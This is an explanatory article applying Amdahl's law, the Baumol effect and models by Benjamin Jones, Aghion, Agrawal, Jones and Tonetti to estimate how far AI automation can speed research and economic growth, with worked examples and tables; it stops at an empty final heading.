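# Amdahl's law and Baumol effects as limits on partly automated innovation

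## What do Amdahl's law and the Baumol effect say about innovation?

Amdahl's law and the Baumol effect are two arguments about what happens when one part of a process improves much faster than the rest. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, is that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part originally took. The Baumol effect, from economics, is that work whose productivity hardly grows becomes steadily more expensive relative to everything else, and often takes a growing share of spending. Both date from papers published in 1967. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to argue about how much sooner new products will arrive if AI takes over much of the research.

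A new product passes through an innovation pipeline with five stages: invention, testing, regulatory approval (where required), manufacturing and adoption by customers. William Baumol (2006) recalls in *The Arts in the “New Economy”* that the economist Joseph Schumpeter used "innovation" in the same wide sense, to cover everything from the birth of an idea to the full use of what came out of it. The time each stage takes varies by product. A medicine spends years in human trials, while a phone app may need no official approval. The binding stage is the one that currently sets the pace for the whole pipeline.

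Some argue that AI which automates research will speed up innovation only modestly, because the other stages will stay slow. Blekhman makes this case for biomedical research in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, breeding mice of the right genotype takes many months, and recruiting people for a clinical study can take years. AI that reads papers and proposes hypotheses doesn't shorten any of these steps. If reading and hypothesising take up 5 per cent of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by slightly less than 5 per cent. By contrast, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, roughly a tenfold acceleration.

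### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s many computer designers expected the next big advances to come from having many processors work on one problem in parallel. Gene Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, thought the gains would disappoint. About 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary computing runs were "housekeeping", the work of managing data, which apparently had to be done in sequence. A specially designed system might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Halving it would leave 20 per cent of the original work, so the machine could run at most five times as fast, even if everything else took no time. Cutting it to a third would leave about 13 per cent and raise the limit to a little over seven times. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

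The 1967 paper contains no equations, and the formula that bears Amdahl's name came later. It takes two steps to derive. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let f be the fraction of that time which some improvement speeds up s times. The untouched part still takes 1 − f. The improved part takes f/s. The new total is the sum of the two, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

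speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches, but never exceeds, 1/(1 − f). In a standard textbook example from Saylor Academy, 95 per cent of a program can run in parallel, so no number of processors will make it more than 20 times as fast.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the formula to science and engineering. In pure mathematics, perhaps 90 per cent of what holds work back is thinking and routine labour, which limits the speedup to ten times. In commercial aviation, which involves prototypes, test flights, safety certificates and fleets to replace, AI can perhaps address 30 per cent, which limits the speedup to about 1.4 times. These percentages are Duraisamy's rough, unmeasured judgements, and Duraisamy grants that they could change once AI crosses some threshold. The law itself is beyond dispute, and Liang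 (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, describes it as just algebra on the definition of a serial fraction. People who disagree about AI and innovation disagree about the size of f and about whether the rest of the pipeline will stay as it is.

Amdahl did not think bottlenecks were permanent. In the same paper, he remarked that engineers had overcome every obstacle so far, although it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

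### A twelve-year medicine

To see how the formula works on a pipeline, suppose a medicine takes 12 years to reach patients: 4 years of discovery, 6.5 years of trials, 1 year of regulatory review and half a year to launch. AI then improves only discovery.

| Stage (illustrative figures, in years) | Before AI | Discovery ten times faster | Instant discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
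| Trials | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Review | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Launch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 12 | 8.4 | 8 |
| Speedup of the whole | 1 | 1.43 | 1.5 |

The durations are roughly realistic. OpenAI gives a median of 8.3 years for the clinical development of innovative drugs, and 12 to 15 years for the full path from research to approval.

Discovery takes 4 of the 12 years, so f is 1/3 and the overall speedup cannot exceed 1.5. Making discovery ten times faster saves 3.6 years, and any further improvement, however capable the AI, can save less than five months more. Trials then take up 77 per cent of the total time, up from 54 per cent, so shortening them is now the better way to get the medicine sooner. Halving them saves 3.25 years, about eight times what is left to gain from discovery. With discovery ten times faster and trials half as long, the medicine arrives in 5.15 years, a speedup of 2.3.

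The calculation assumes that the stages do not overlap, that the later ones take as long as they did before, and that the job stays the same size. None of these assumptions has to hold. A company can build its factory while the last trial is still running. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected to Amdahl in 1988 that people with faster machines take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones early. Faster discovery may also produce better drugs, and if a drug were almost certain to work, its trials might become something of a formality. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* calls this last argument tempting but holds that a better molecule does not by itself shorten the timetable, because somebody still has to recruit 1,000 patients across 10 sites, satisfy unclear regulatory requirements and ship temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals in several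 states.

### Why more candidates need not mean more products

So far we have looked at how long one medicine takes. Engineers call the time a single project needs from start to finish its latency. Throughput is the number of projects finished in a year. A pipeline can have long latency and high throughput, as a long production line does. Yield is the share of projects entering a stage that pass it. Amdahl's formula deals only with the latency of a project that succeeds.

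Suppose a country's hospitals can test 65 medicines at once, and each test takes 6.5 years whether the medicine passes or fails. The hospitals can then start ten new tests a year. If laboratories supply ten candidates a year and one in ten passes, patients get one new medicine a year.

Now AI multiplies discovery by ten, and the laboratories supply 100 candidates a year. The hospitals still start ten. The other 90 join a queue. After five years 450 candidates are waiting, enough to fill the vacant places for the next 45 years, and patients still get one new medicine a year. A candidate that has to wait its turn also reaches them later than it would have before, so that faster discovery has lengthened its latency. The arithmetic is simple:

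products per year = (candidates per year or places per year, whichever is smaller) × yield

When candidates are plentiful, the only terms on the right-hand side that can raise output are the number of trial places that open each year and the yield, the share of tested candidates that pass. More hospitals would add places, and so would shorter trials, since a trial half as long frees its place twice as often. Yield can rise through better selection, which matters far more with 100 candidates for ten places than it did when laboratories sent everything they had. If better selection lets two in ten pass instead of one, patients get twice as many medicines from the same number of trials. An AI that is good at discovery could plausibly improve selection, but a calculation of years saved in the laboratory would not count this benefit.

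Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in a decade is about how much gets done, which is closer to throughput than to latency. More trials at once, or trials that fail less often, would count towards it even if each trial took as long as ever. A tenfold cut in latency would mean taking the hypothetical medicine from idea to patient in 1.2 years, which no improvement in discovery alone can achieve.

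Generating too many candidates can even reduce output. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes how this could happen in chip design. AI agents can generate more variants of a circuit than the checking software and the engineers can examine. The variants then compete for the same software licences and reviewers' hours, so the number of accepted changes can fall as the number of candidates rises. Wang infers this rather than measuring it in a real design team, but the mechanism is ordinary congestion and doesn't depend on anything specific to chips.

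### The Baumol effect

Queues are about capacity, and capacity costs money. The Baumol effect concerns what happens to that cost when productivity elsewhere takes off.

The usual illustration of the Baumol effect is a string quartet. In a book on the performing arts quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, Baumol and fellow economist William Bowen observed that nobody had managed to perform a 45-minute Schubert quartet with much less than three hours of human labour (four players for 45 minutes each). Carmakers, by contrast, had cut their labour enormously. The players' pay must still rise, because, as Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease* explains, a quartet that paid the wages of Beethoven's day would lose its cellist to a better-paid job. Wages therefore rise with productivity in the rest of the economy while output per player does not, so each performance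 costs more.

*Baumol Effect Is A Blessing, Not A Disease*, from Inside the Arts, reproduces the economist Alex Tabarrok's figures for a performance of Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, which takes 2.66 hours of labour. That labour cost $3.02 at the average wage of 1826, $1.14 an hour, and costs about $70 at a later wage of $26.44. Someone on the average wage still works 2.66 hours to pay for the performance, so it has become more expensive only relative to things that became cheaper.

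Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned this into a model with two sectors. In the slow sector an hour of labour always produces the same amount, a. In the fast sector it produces b at the start, and this grows at a rate r, so that after t years it is b·e^(rt). Both sectors pay the same hourly wage, w. The labour cost of one unit is the wage divided by output per hour: w/a in the slow sector, w/(b·e^(rt)) in the fast one. Dividing the first by the second, the wage cancels:

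cost of slow product ÷ cost of fast product = (b/a) · e^(rt)

The ratio grows without limit, whatever happens to wages. How much people spend on each product depends on how they respond to the prices.

According to Baumol's *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, the number of watches one worker can make in a year rose more than a hundredfold over three hundred years, while productivity in live violin playing has probably not even doubled. Suppose, with invented figures, that a concert and a watch each take three hours of work at first, and that people always buy one watch for every concert.

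| Productivity of watchmaking | Hours of work per watch | Price of a concert, in watches | Concerts' share of spending | Concert-and-watch pairs from 600 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 2 | 67% | 133 |
| 10 times | 0.3 | 10 | 91% | 182 |
| 100 times | 0.03 | 100 | 99% | 198 |

The final column follows Amdahl's formula with f equal to one half. The economy can at most double its output of pairs, however productive the watchmakers become. Coey (2025) finds the same limit in an imaginary economy that makes houses and computer code in equal numbers and starts with half its labour in each. Baumol reached the general conclusion in 1967 that if the two outputs stay in fixed proportion, nearly all labour ends up in the slow sector and growth falls towards zero.

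That result depends heavily on the fixed proportion. Baumol also considered a case where buyers always divide their spending between the two products in the same way. Concerts then never take more than half the money, but people buy fewer and fewer of them for each watch, and in the long run the slow product may all but disappear. Baumol thought this had already happened to large stately houses.

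Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, or how readily more of one thing can make up for less of another. It is the percentage by which the relative quantities change when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. At zero, buyers keep to fixed proportions, as in the table. At one, spending shares stay constant. Above one, people switch so much towards the cheaper thing that its share of spending rises. Below one, the share of the slow, expensive thing rises, and every input is essential, meaning that no quantity of the others can fully replace it.

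The same measure applies to the inputs of production, and so to the stages of a pipeline. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones base their account of AI on an elasticity below one. They call this "weak link" production because the essential tasks in shortest supply, the weak links, limit total output however productive the other tasks become. They conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

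Computing, one of the fastest-moving industries of its time, is a real example. In the 1980s, Baumol cited estimates that labour-intensive work such as writing software had risen from perhaps 20 per cent of computation budgets to about 80 per cent during the 1970s. Hardware had become so cheap that most of the spending went on labour. The figures are rough, but the change is very large for a single decade.

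### Time and money

Amdahl's law and the Baumol effect can share the same arithmetic, but they measure different things. Amdahl's law concerns time in a sequence and doesn't involve prices. The Baumol effect concerns prices and shares of spending, and would hold even if all the work happened at once. A stage can therefore cause a long delay while adding little to spending, or the reverse. Waiting to see whether patients are still well after five years may take little labour, but more money can't shorten the wait. Checking a million documents by hand could use up a budget yet cause almost no delay if enough people share the work.

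The two limits also have different remedies. Money can relieve the Baumol effect, and more of it should be available because, as Baumol argued in 2006, the growth that causes the cost problem also provides the means to deal with it. In the example of the medicine queue, a richer society could pay for 650 trial places instead of 65 and bring ten medicines a year to patients instead of one, but each medicine would still spend 6.5 years in trials.

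Coey warns against reading too much into slow measured growth. In the economy of houses and code, measured growth can fall to zero while the supply of code grows rapidly, because code has become so cheap that it makes up almost none of total spending. People may still be far better off than before. Coey's other point weakens the pessimistic case more. The elasticity of substitution can change, because the more expensive the slow product becomes, the more people gain by inventing a substitute for it. For example, most people now hear Schubert's quartets on recordings, and Baumol conceded as early as 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance.

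In a pipeline, the corresponding substitute would be a cheaper or quicker way to test whether something works. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that sciences will speed up at different rates, depending on how well each can remove the bottleneck of checking its results. Mathematics has a head start because a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language, whereas a medicine still has to be tested in people.

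## How much faster does research get if AI does only part of it?

Amdahl's formula keeps people and money at the stage of research where they started. Real laboratories can move them, so one that saves money on data analysis can hire another technician. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models a budget that can move between stages and calculates how much more progress a research dollar buys as AI improves. The model takes the "weak link" idea from an earlier account of AI and growth that Jones co-wrote with Aghion, and applies it to a single field of research, whose goal may be as narrow as finding the shape of one protein or as broad as lengthening human life.

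### Tasks, machines and bottlenecks

Research in this model consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. "Machine" covers any research equipment, including centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if doing so gets more work done per dollar than paying a person.

Jones needs three quantities. The share of tasks that machines do is γ (gamma). How productive machines are at those tasks, on average, is M. How much a slow task holds back all the others depends on θ (theta), the bottleneck parameter. To see what θ does, write r for the amount of work a laboratory gets done on one task. The rate of progress is proportional to a kind of average of r over all the tasks:

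progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

If θ were 1, the formula would give the ordinary average, and a high enough output on one task could make up for a low output on another. Jones assumes that θ is negative. At θ = −1 the formula gives the harmonic average, which is 1 divided by the average of the numbers' reciprocals. If a field has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and a machine becomes infinitely good at one of them, the ordinary average goes to infinity, but the harmonic average rises only to 2. Jones (2026) used this harmonic average example in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, to show how strong bottlenecks can be. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the smallest output, so progress in the example stays at 1.

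The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − θ). It is one half at θ = −1 and zero at minus infinity.

### Infinitely good machines

When θ = −1, 1/r can be read as the time a task needs per unit of work, and progress is faster when the total time for all tasks is shorter. The laboratory has a fixed budget to divide among the tasks. Doubling the money for a task halves its time, so one more dollar saves time equal to the task's current time divided by its current spending. In the best division of the budget, this ratio is the same for every task, because otherwise the laboratory could save time by moving a dollar from one task to another. Tasks that take a third of the money therefore also take a third of the time.

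Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research and development spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones assigns machines the remaining third. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, their third of the time would disappear, which by itself would make progress 1.5 times as fast. Their third of the budget could also move to the human tasks, giving those tasks 1.5 times as much money. The time needed for the human tasks would then fall from 2/3 of the original total to 2/3 of 2/3, or 4/9, so progress would be 9/4, or 2.25, times as fast as before.

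Even this assumes too much of AI, because much of the non-labour third pays for buildings, materials, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinitely good AI would remove a sixth of the time and free a sixth of the money for the remaining tasks. Research would then take 5/6 × 5/6, or 25/36, of the original time, making progress 1.44 times as fast.

The formula for machines that improve by a finite amount needs three more letters. Let k be the machines' share of spending, let λ (lambda) be the number of times better they become, and let n stand for 1 − 1/θ, which is 2 when θ = −1. Then:

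speedup = 1 / [(1 − k) + k/λ^(1/n)]^n

If k is one third, research progresses 1.7 times as fast with machines ten times better than today's, and twice as fast with machines a hundred times better. Even infinitely better machines would raise the pace to only 2.25 times the original.

### When AI takes over human tasks

AI can also take over tasks that people do now. Suppose machines start with half of all tasks, and let ρ (rho) be the fraction of today's human tasks that people keep. If machines are infinitely good, only those remaining human tasks use any time or money, and the limit becomes 1/[ρ(1 − k)]^n. With 1 − k = 2/3 and n = 2, if AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and ρ(1 − k) is one half, so progress can be at most 4 times as fast. If AI takes over 90 per cent, ρ(1 − k) is 1/15 and progress can be at most 225 times as fast.

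Jones's formulas give these speedups for θ = −1:

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines as good as today's | Machines ten times better | Machines infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 8.1 | 36 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | No limit |

Automating more research tasks without improving the machines speeds up progress surprisingly little. At the starting point, machines do half the tasks and account for a third of spending, which at θ = −1 means they do four times as much per dollar as people. Having machines do every task would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If machines did only as much per dollar as people, automating the remaining tasks would bring no gain.

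Automating the first quarter of the human tasks raises the limit in the last column from 2.25 to 4, while going from 75 to 90 per cent raises it from 36 to 225. The limit quadruples each time the remaining human work halves, because half as many tasks are left and each can have twice as much money. The last few tasks matter so much because by then they take nearly all the time and the whole budget.

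Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the acceleration in economic growth that came with the industrial revolution. On these assumptions, AI must take over at least 53 per cent of the human tasks to reach that speed, even if the machines are infinitely good. At 60 per cent, the machines need to be roughly a hundred times better than today's, and at 80 per cent, about ten times better. Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If computers can do no more than half of what human researchers now do, even such a datacentre would fall short of a tenfold acceleration.

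The large figures also assume that telescopes and accelerators become infinitely good along with AI. Jones warns that such gains will be harder to reach if this equipment does not improve. Suppose again that AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other half stay as they are. If AI then takes over 90 per cent of the human tasks, progress becomes at most 18 times as fast, instead of 225. A tenfold gain requires AI to take over 78 per cent of the human tasks, and even if it takes over all of them, progress is at most 36 times as fast.

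### Amdahl's law as a special case

As θ goes to minus infinity, 1/θ goes to zero and n, which is 1 − 1/θ, goes to 1. The formula for better machines becomes:

speedup = 1 / [(1 − k) + k/λ]

This is Amdahl's formula, with the machines' share of spending replacing the share of time and λ replacing the speedup factor. With k at one third, the limit is 1.5. The formula now assumes that the tasks are done in fixed proportions, like the concerts and watches in the Baumol example, and that the laboratory spends whatever it saves on more of every task.

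Jones instead associates Amdahl's law with θ = −1, because the time a computing job takes is the sum of the times its parts take. This is also correct if no money is reallocated. The figure of 2.25 was the product of a gain of 1.5 from eliminating machine time, which Amdahl's law includes, and another gain of 1.5 from reallocating money, which it does not.

With 90 per cent of the human tasks in an innovation pipeline automated, the maximum speedup is 225-fold if the freed money speeds up the remaining work and 15-fold if it doesn't. The lower figure is the safer guide for fields where the last stage is mostly waiting, which money can't shorten.

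The next table shows how the limits depend on θ. Every row except the first assumes that the AI or other machine doing the task is infinitely good.

| | θ = −1/2 | θ = −1 | θ → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Speedup, all current machine tasks | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Speedup, half of current machine tasks | 1.7 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| Speedup, all machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 8 | 4 | 2 |
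| Speedup, all machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 3,375 | 225 | 15 |
| Human tasks AI must take over for a tenfold speedup | 30% | 53% | 85% |

The choice of θ hardly matters while AI does only tasks that machines already do, since every result lies between 1.2 and 3.4. Once AI also does most of the human work, the result depends more on θ than on anything else in the model.

### How good is the evidence on θ?

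Jones takes the value of −1 for θ from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, not from data on AI. The study estimated the parameter separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found it to be below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. But the study compared teams of people. Applying its estimate to AI assumes that a weak co-author holds back a strong one much as a slow experiment holds back a fast computer, which is plausible but uncertain.

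A second line of evidence is historical. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression would take Jones a lifetime by hand, but a computer does it in about a minute. Economics has not sped up nearly that much. Astronomers can see much farther with telescopes than with the naked eye, yet they still struggle to explain dark matter. These cases suggest strong bottlenecks, although Jones admits in the talk that it is hard to know how to measure progress in economics. But discovery could also have kept a steady pace with fairly weak bottlenecks if the questions became harder as the tools improved.

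As a remedy, Jones proposes turning AI benchmarks into experiments. Researchers would pick an outcome, list the tasks that lead to it, vary the effort on each and measure how much the outcome changes. PaperBench, a test from 2025, comes close to supplying such a list. It divides the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI at the time could do 21 per cent of them. Such scores can mislead, however, because they add up correct answers, even though a few errors can make a whole project fail, as when a rocket that is 98 per cent correct explodes.

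### Prices, people and new tasks

Jones holds wages and equipment prices fixed, on the grounds that research and development is only about 3 per cent of the economy. This is reasonable for a single laboratory, but if AI speeds up every laboratory at once, they will all try to hire the same people. To make progress 2.25 times as fast, the field needs 50 per cent more human research time at the old wage. If it can't find any more people, the extra money only bids up salaries, and progress is only 1.5 times as fast.

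A shortage of researchers matters less when AI also takes over human tasks, because the people it displaces can work on the remaining ones. With 90 per cent automated and no new recruits, the limit is 150 instead of 225. But Jones also assumes, for simplicity, that researchers are equally productive at every task. To reach 150, displaced statisticians, for example, would have to become as good at surgery on mice as the people who do it now.

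The list of tasks in Jones's model is also fixed, though Jones accepts that new tools can create new work for people. In a discussion of the model, the economist Bronwyn Hall gives the example of particle physics, where computers transformed some central tasks, but people still do a large share of the important ones. Checking is a likely source of new work. Where one mistake can ruin a project, laboratories will add steps to catch AI's mistakes, unless AI becomes good enough at checking itself.

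A fixed list of tasks can also make the outlook too pessimistic. If AI makes an experiment unnecessary, that experiment is no longer a bottleneck, but in Jones's model tasks can only become faster or cheaper, never unnecessary.

### The first jump and the long run

The speedups so far apply immediately after AI improves. Later growth depends on whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder, which Jones represents with another parameter, φ (phi). If Z is the level of whatever the research improves, such as the number of components on a chip, then the yearly gain in Z is proportional to Z^φ, and its percentage growth is proportional to Z^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, percentage growth slows as Z rises unless research effort keeps increasing.

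Evidence suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. In every case, effort rose substantially while its productivity fell sharply. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work alongside other studies and reaches much the same view, with some exceptions.

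The number of chip researchers has risen eighteenfold since the early 1970s, or between 6 and 7 per cent a year. If AI made chip research 2.25 times as productive, once, while the number of researchers kept growing at that rate, chips would at first improve 2.25 times as fast. This faster progress would bring harder problems sooner, so growth would fall back towards its old rate. Chips would end up about 12 years ahead of where they would otherwise have been, which is how long the research workforce would take to grow to 2.25 times its size. A single 225-fold speedup would put them about 80 years ahead, if physics allowed it. AI would have to keep improving or taking over more tasks to keep growth permanently higher.

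Jones rightly points out that even a modest acceleration would be worth a great deal if it lasted. If productivity grew 2.6 per cent a year instead of 1.8, a speedup of 1.44, people would be about 50 times richer after 150 years instead of about 15 times. Given the evidence of Bloom and colleagues, though, no single improvement in AI would sustain such a rate for that long.

Bloom and colleagues use "harder to find" to mean that it takes more scientists to keep up the same percentage growth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) note in *AI in Science* that this is a demanding standard. Chip research has become much less productive by this standard, even though each scientist may well be adding more in absolute terms than in the 1970s.

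AI might also ease whatever is making ideas harder to find. One suspected cause is that each person can master only a shrinking share of what is known. In the San Francisco talk, Jones described a study of papers and patents by Hill and colleagues. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact they had, and this drop was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s. A language model trained on text from every field doesn't have this problem to the same degree. If it helps researchers combine distant ideas, they could keep making advances for longer than past trends suggest, though no one has yet measured how large this effect is.

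### Research as a search

Agrawal and colleagues instead model research as a series of stages in which a team comes up with a question, finds an idea that might answer it, designs something to try and then tests it. AI helps the team search the vast number of possible combinations at each stage. Their running example is the search for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. A chemist who picks molecules at random has almost no chance of success. An AI model trained on earlier results proposes molecules that are more likely to work, so the team needs fewer tests to find one.

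Output per scientist in this model is the product of the productivities of the four stages:

output per scientist = questions × ideas × designs × tests

In Agrawal and colleagues' formula, doubling the productivity of any one stage of research doubles total output. If AI makes design a hundred times as productive, output rises a hundredfold, even if testing gets no faster. In Jones's model at θ = −1, output could not rise that much. Agrawal and colleagues say that a bottleneck at any stage can hold science back, but in their formula a slow stage lowers output without limiting how much the other stages can contribute.

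The definitions do impose a limit, however. Only the last term, the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time, can rise indefinitely. The other three are the probabilities that the team finds a question, that it finds a usable idea, and that a test of its design succeeds, so none of them can exceed 1. If one test in 20 succeeds today, perfect design can multiply output by at most 20, whereas if one in 10,000 succeeds, the limit is 10,000.

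The two models can therefore give different results for the same laboratory without either being wrong. Jones models AI that does a given task faster or more cheaply. Agrawal and colleagues model AI that raises the yield of tests, so that each discovery needs fewer of them. When most tests fail, as in the search for new molecules, choosing better candidates can largely make up for a slow testing stage. It can't when most tests already succeed but take a long time, so Jones's figures are the better guide there.

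How well AI selects varies. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to train a model that screens materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. According to Agrawal and colleagues, critics objected that the materials it chose were poor at binding the gas. One of the scientists replied that they had aimed to test methods, not to settle on particular materials. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a much clearer success, but specialist laboratories hired more biologists after its arrival to check and interpret the predictions, according to a 2024 study by Cavalli cited by Agrawal and colleagues.

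Agrawal and colleagues also expect, as a working assumption, that some stages will still need human judgement for the next ten years or so. Their own evidence shows how quickly this assumption could become outdated. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, leading models scored below about 9 per cent in early 2024, and one reached 87.5 per cent by the end of that year. Scores fell back to low single digits on a harder version in 2025, but by January 2026 the best systems had reached 54 per cent, close to the 60 per cent of a typical person.

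## What do Baumol effects do to costs and growth as automation spreads?

Benjamin Jones's model of research treats wages and prices as fixed because one field is too small to change them. When machines take over work across a whole economy, prices do change, and growth comes to depend on the work machines can't yet do.

### A limit that disappears at 100 per cent

Aghion and colleagues turned this into a model of AI and growth in which people make some goods and machines make the rest. Every good is essential because the elasticity of substitution between goods is below one. Each time machines take over another good, the share of income that goes to machines rises. But machines also accumulate while the number of workers stays the same, so machine-made goods keep getting cheaper, which lowers that share. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human-made goods every year,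 the economy can grow at a steady rate while the machines' share of income levels off at around a third. People still earn about two-thirds of all income when they make almost none of the goods, because the few goods they make are expensive relative to the rest.

Charles Jones, who built the model with Aghion and Benjamin Jones, uses radiologists as an example in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Radiologists are more numerous and earn more than in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of their job, and faster scan reading makes the other parts more valuable. By contrast, Charles Jones expects Uber drivers' pay to fall if AI takes over every task in their job.

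The model also limits how far automation can raise output. Let β (beta) be the share of goods that machines make and σ (sigma) the elasticity of substitution. If machines could make unlimited amounts of their goods, then:

output compared with no automation = [1/(1 − β)]^(1/(1 − σ))

Part of the gain comes from workers moving to the goods that aren't automated, each of which gets 1/(1 − β) times as much labour as before. The rest comes from removing weak links, since the automated goods no longer limit output.

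| Share of goods that machines make | Highest possible output, σ = 0.5 | Highest possible output, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 100 | 27 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 720 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

At 100 per cent automation, output no longer depends on labour and equals the number of machines times their productivity. Part of that output can be used to build more machines. Twice as many machines can build twice as many new ones, so growth no longer slows for lack of workers. If machines also do all the research, their productivity rises faster as their number grows, and the growth rate keeps rising. Explosive growth therefore becomes possible in the model once AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. If either still needs people, the Baumol effect can prevent this.

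No real economy can produce infinite output. As Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out, AI will not create more land or natural resources. Something other than labour would then limit output.

### How much past growth came from automation?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) use a similar model to measure the effects of automation so far. The figures here come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, which they label preliminary. They study total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and machinery combined), which grew by 1.2 per cent a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023.

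To find out how much of this came from automation, they needed to know when machines took over each task, so they used Deep Research, a tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT. For carmaking, for example, they asked it to list 100 essential tasks that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated what percentage of each task machines were doing at ten-year intervals, and they averaged the estimates. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

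The next step is to separate better machines from better people. Labour's productivity, adjusted for its share of income, rose by 2.3 per cent a year. But automation raises this figure even if nobody gets better at any task, because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, losing 1.7 per cent of human tasks a year adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points. The remainder, roughly −0.1 per cent a year, covers people's improvement at particular tasks and everything else that isn't machinery. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible, since a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate was in 1950. Machines must therefore account for nearly all the growth, and by this calculation they improve at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

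This step assumes that the tasks machines take over require, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks still left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex mathematics, are often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines.

They then imagine that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened. Machines would have become so good at their old tasks, and so cheap, that their share of income would have fallen nearly to zero instead of reaching 42 per cent. Improving them further would have added almost nothing to output.

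The 87 per cent figure depends on what counts as automation. A firm replaces a worker when the machine becomes just as cheap, so the switch itself gains the firm nothing. If only the switch counts, automation contributed zero. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have improved.

The result also depends on ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over tasks. If they did so only half as fast as it estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and little support remains for automation as the main source of growth. Changing σ matters less, although the lost growth still ranges from 57 per cent at σ = 0.1 to 134 per cent at σ = 0.5, where productivity would have fallen. The estimates also changed between drafts. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at 5 points or more across the industries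 they studied, but in March they put it at 3 or more. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

### Infinite software

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI became infinitely good today at tasks that account for a share s of all spending, output would be multiplied by [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3. Even automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3.

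These figures are too low for the period after people have had time to adjust. The formula holds the output of every other task fixed, which in effect leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they and everything else that supported their work could move to the remaining tasks and be equally productive there, output would rise by 78 per cent instead of 19. The actual gain would presumably fall between the two, since a lawyer would need time to retrain as an electrician.

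The choice of σ also makes a large difference. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Charles Jones's summer 2026 journal article in which output rises by 19 per cent when AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, but it gives 35 per cent at σ = 0.3.

### The flywheel

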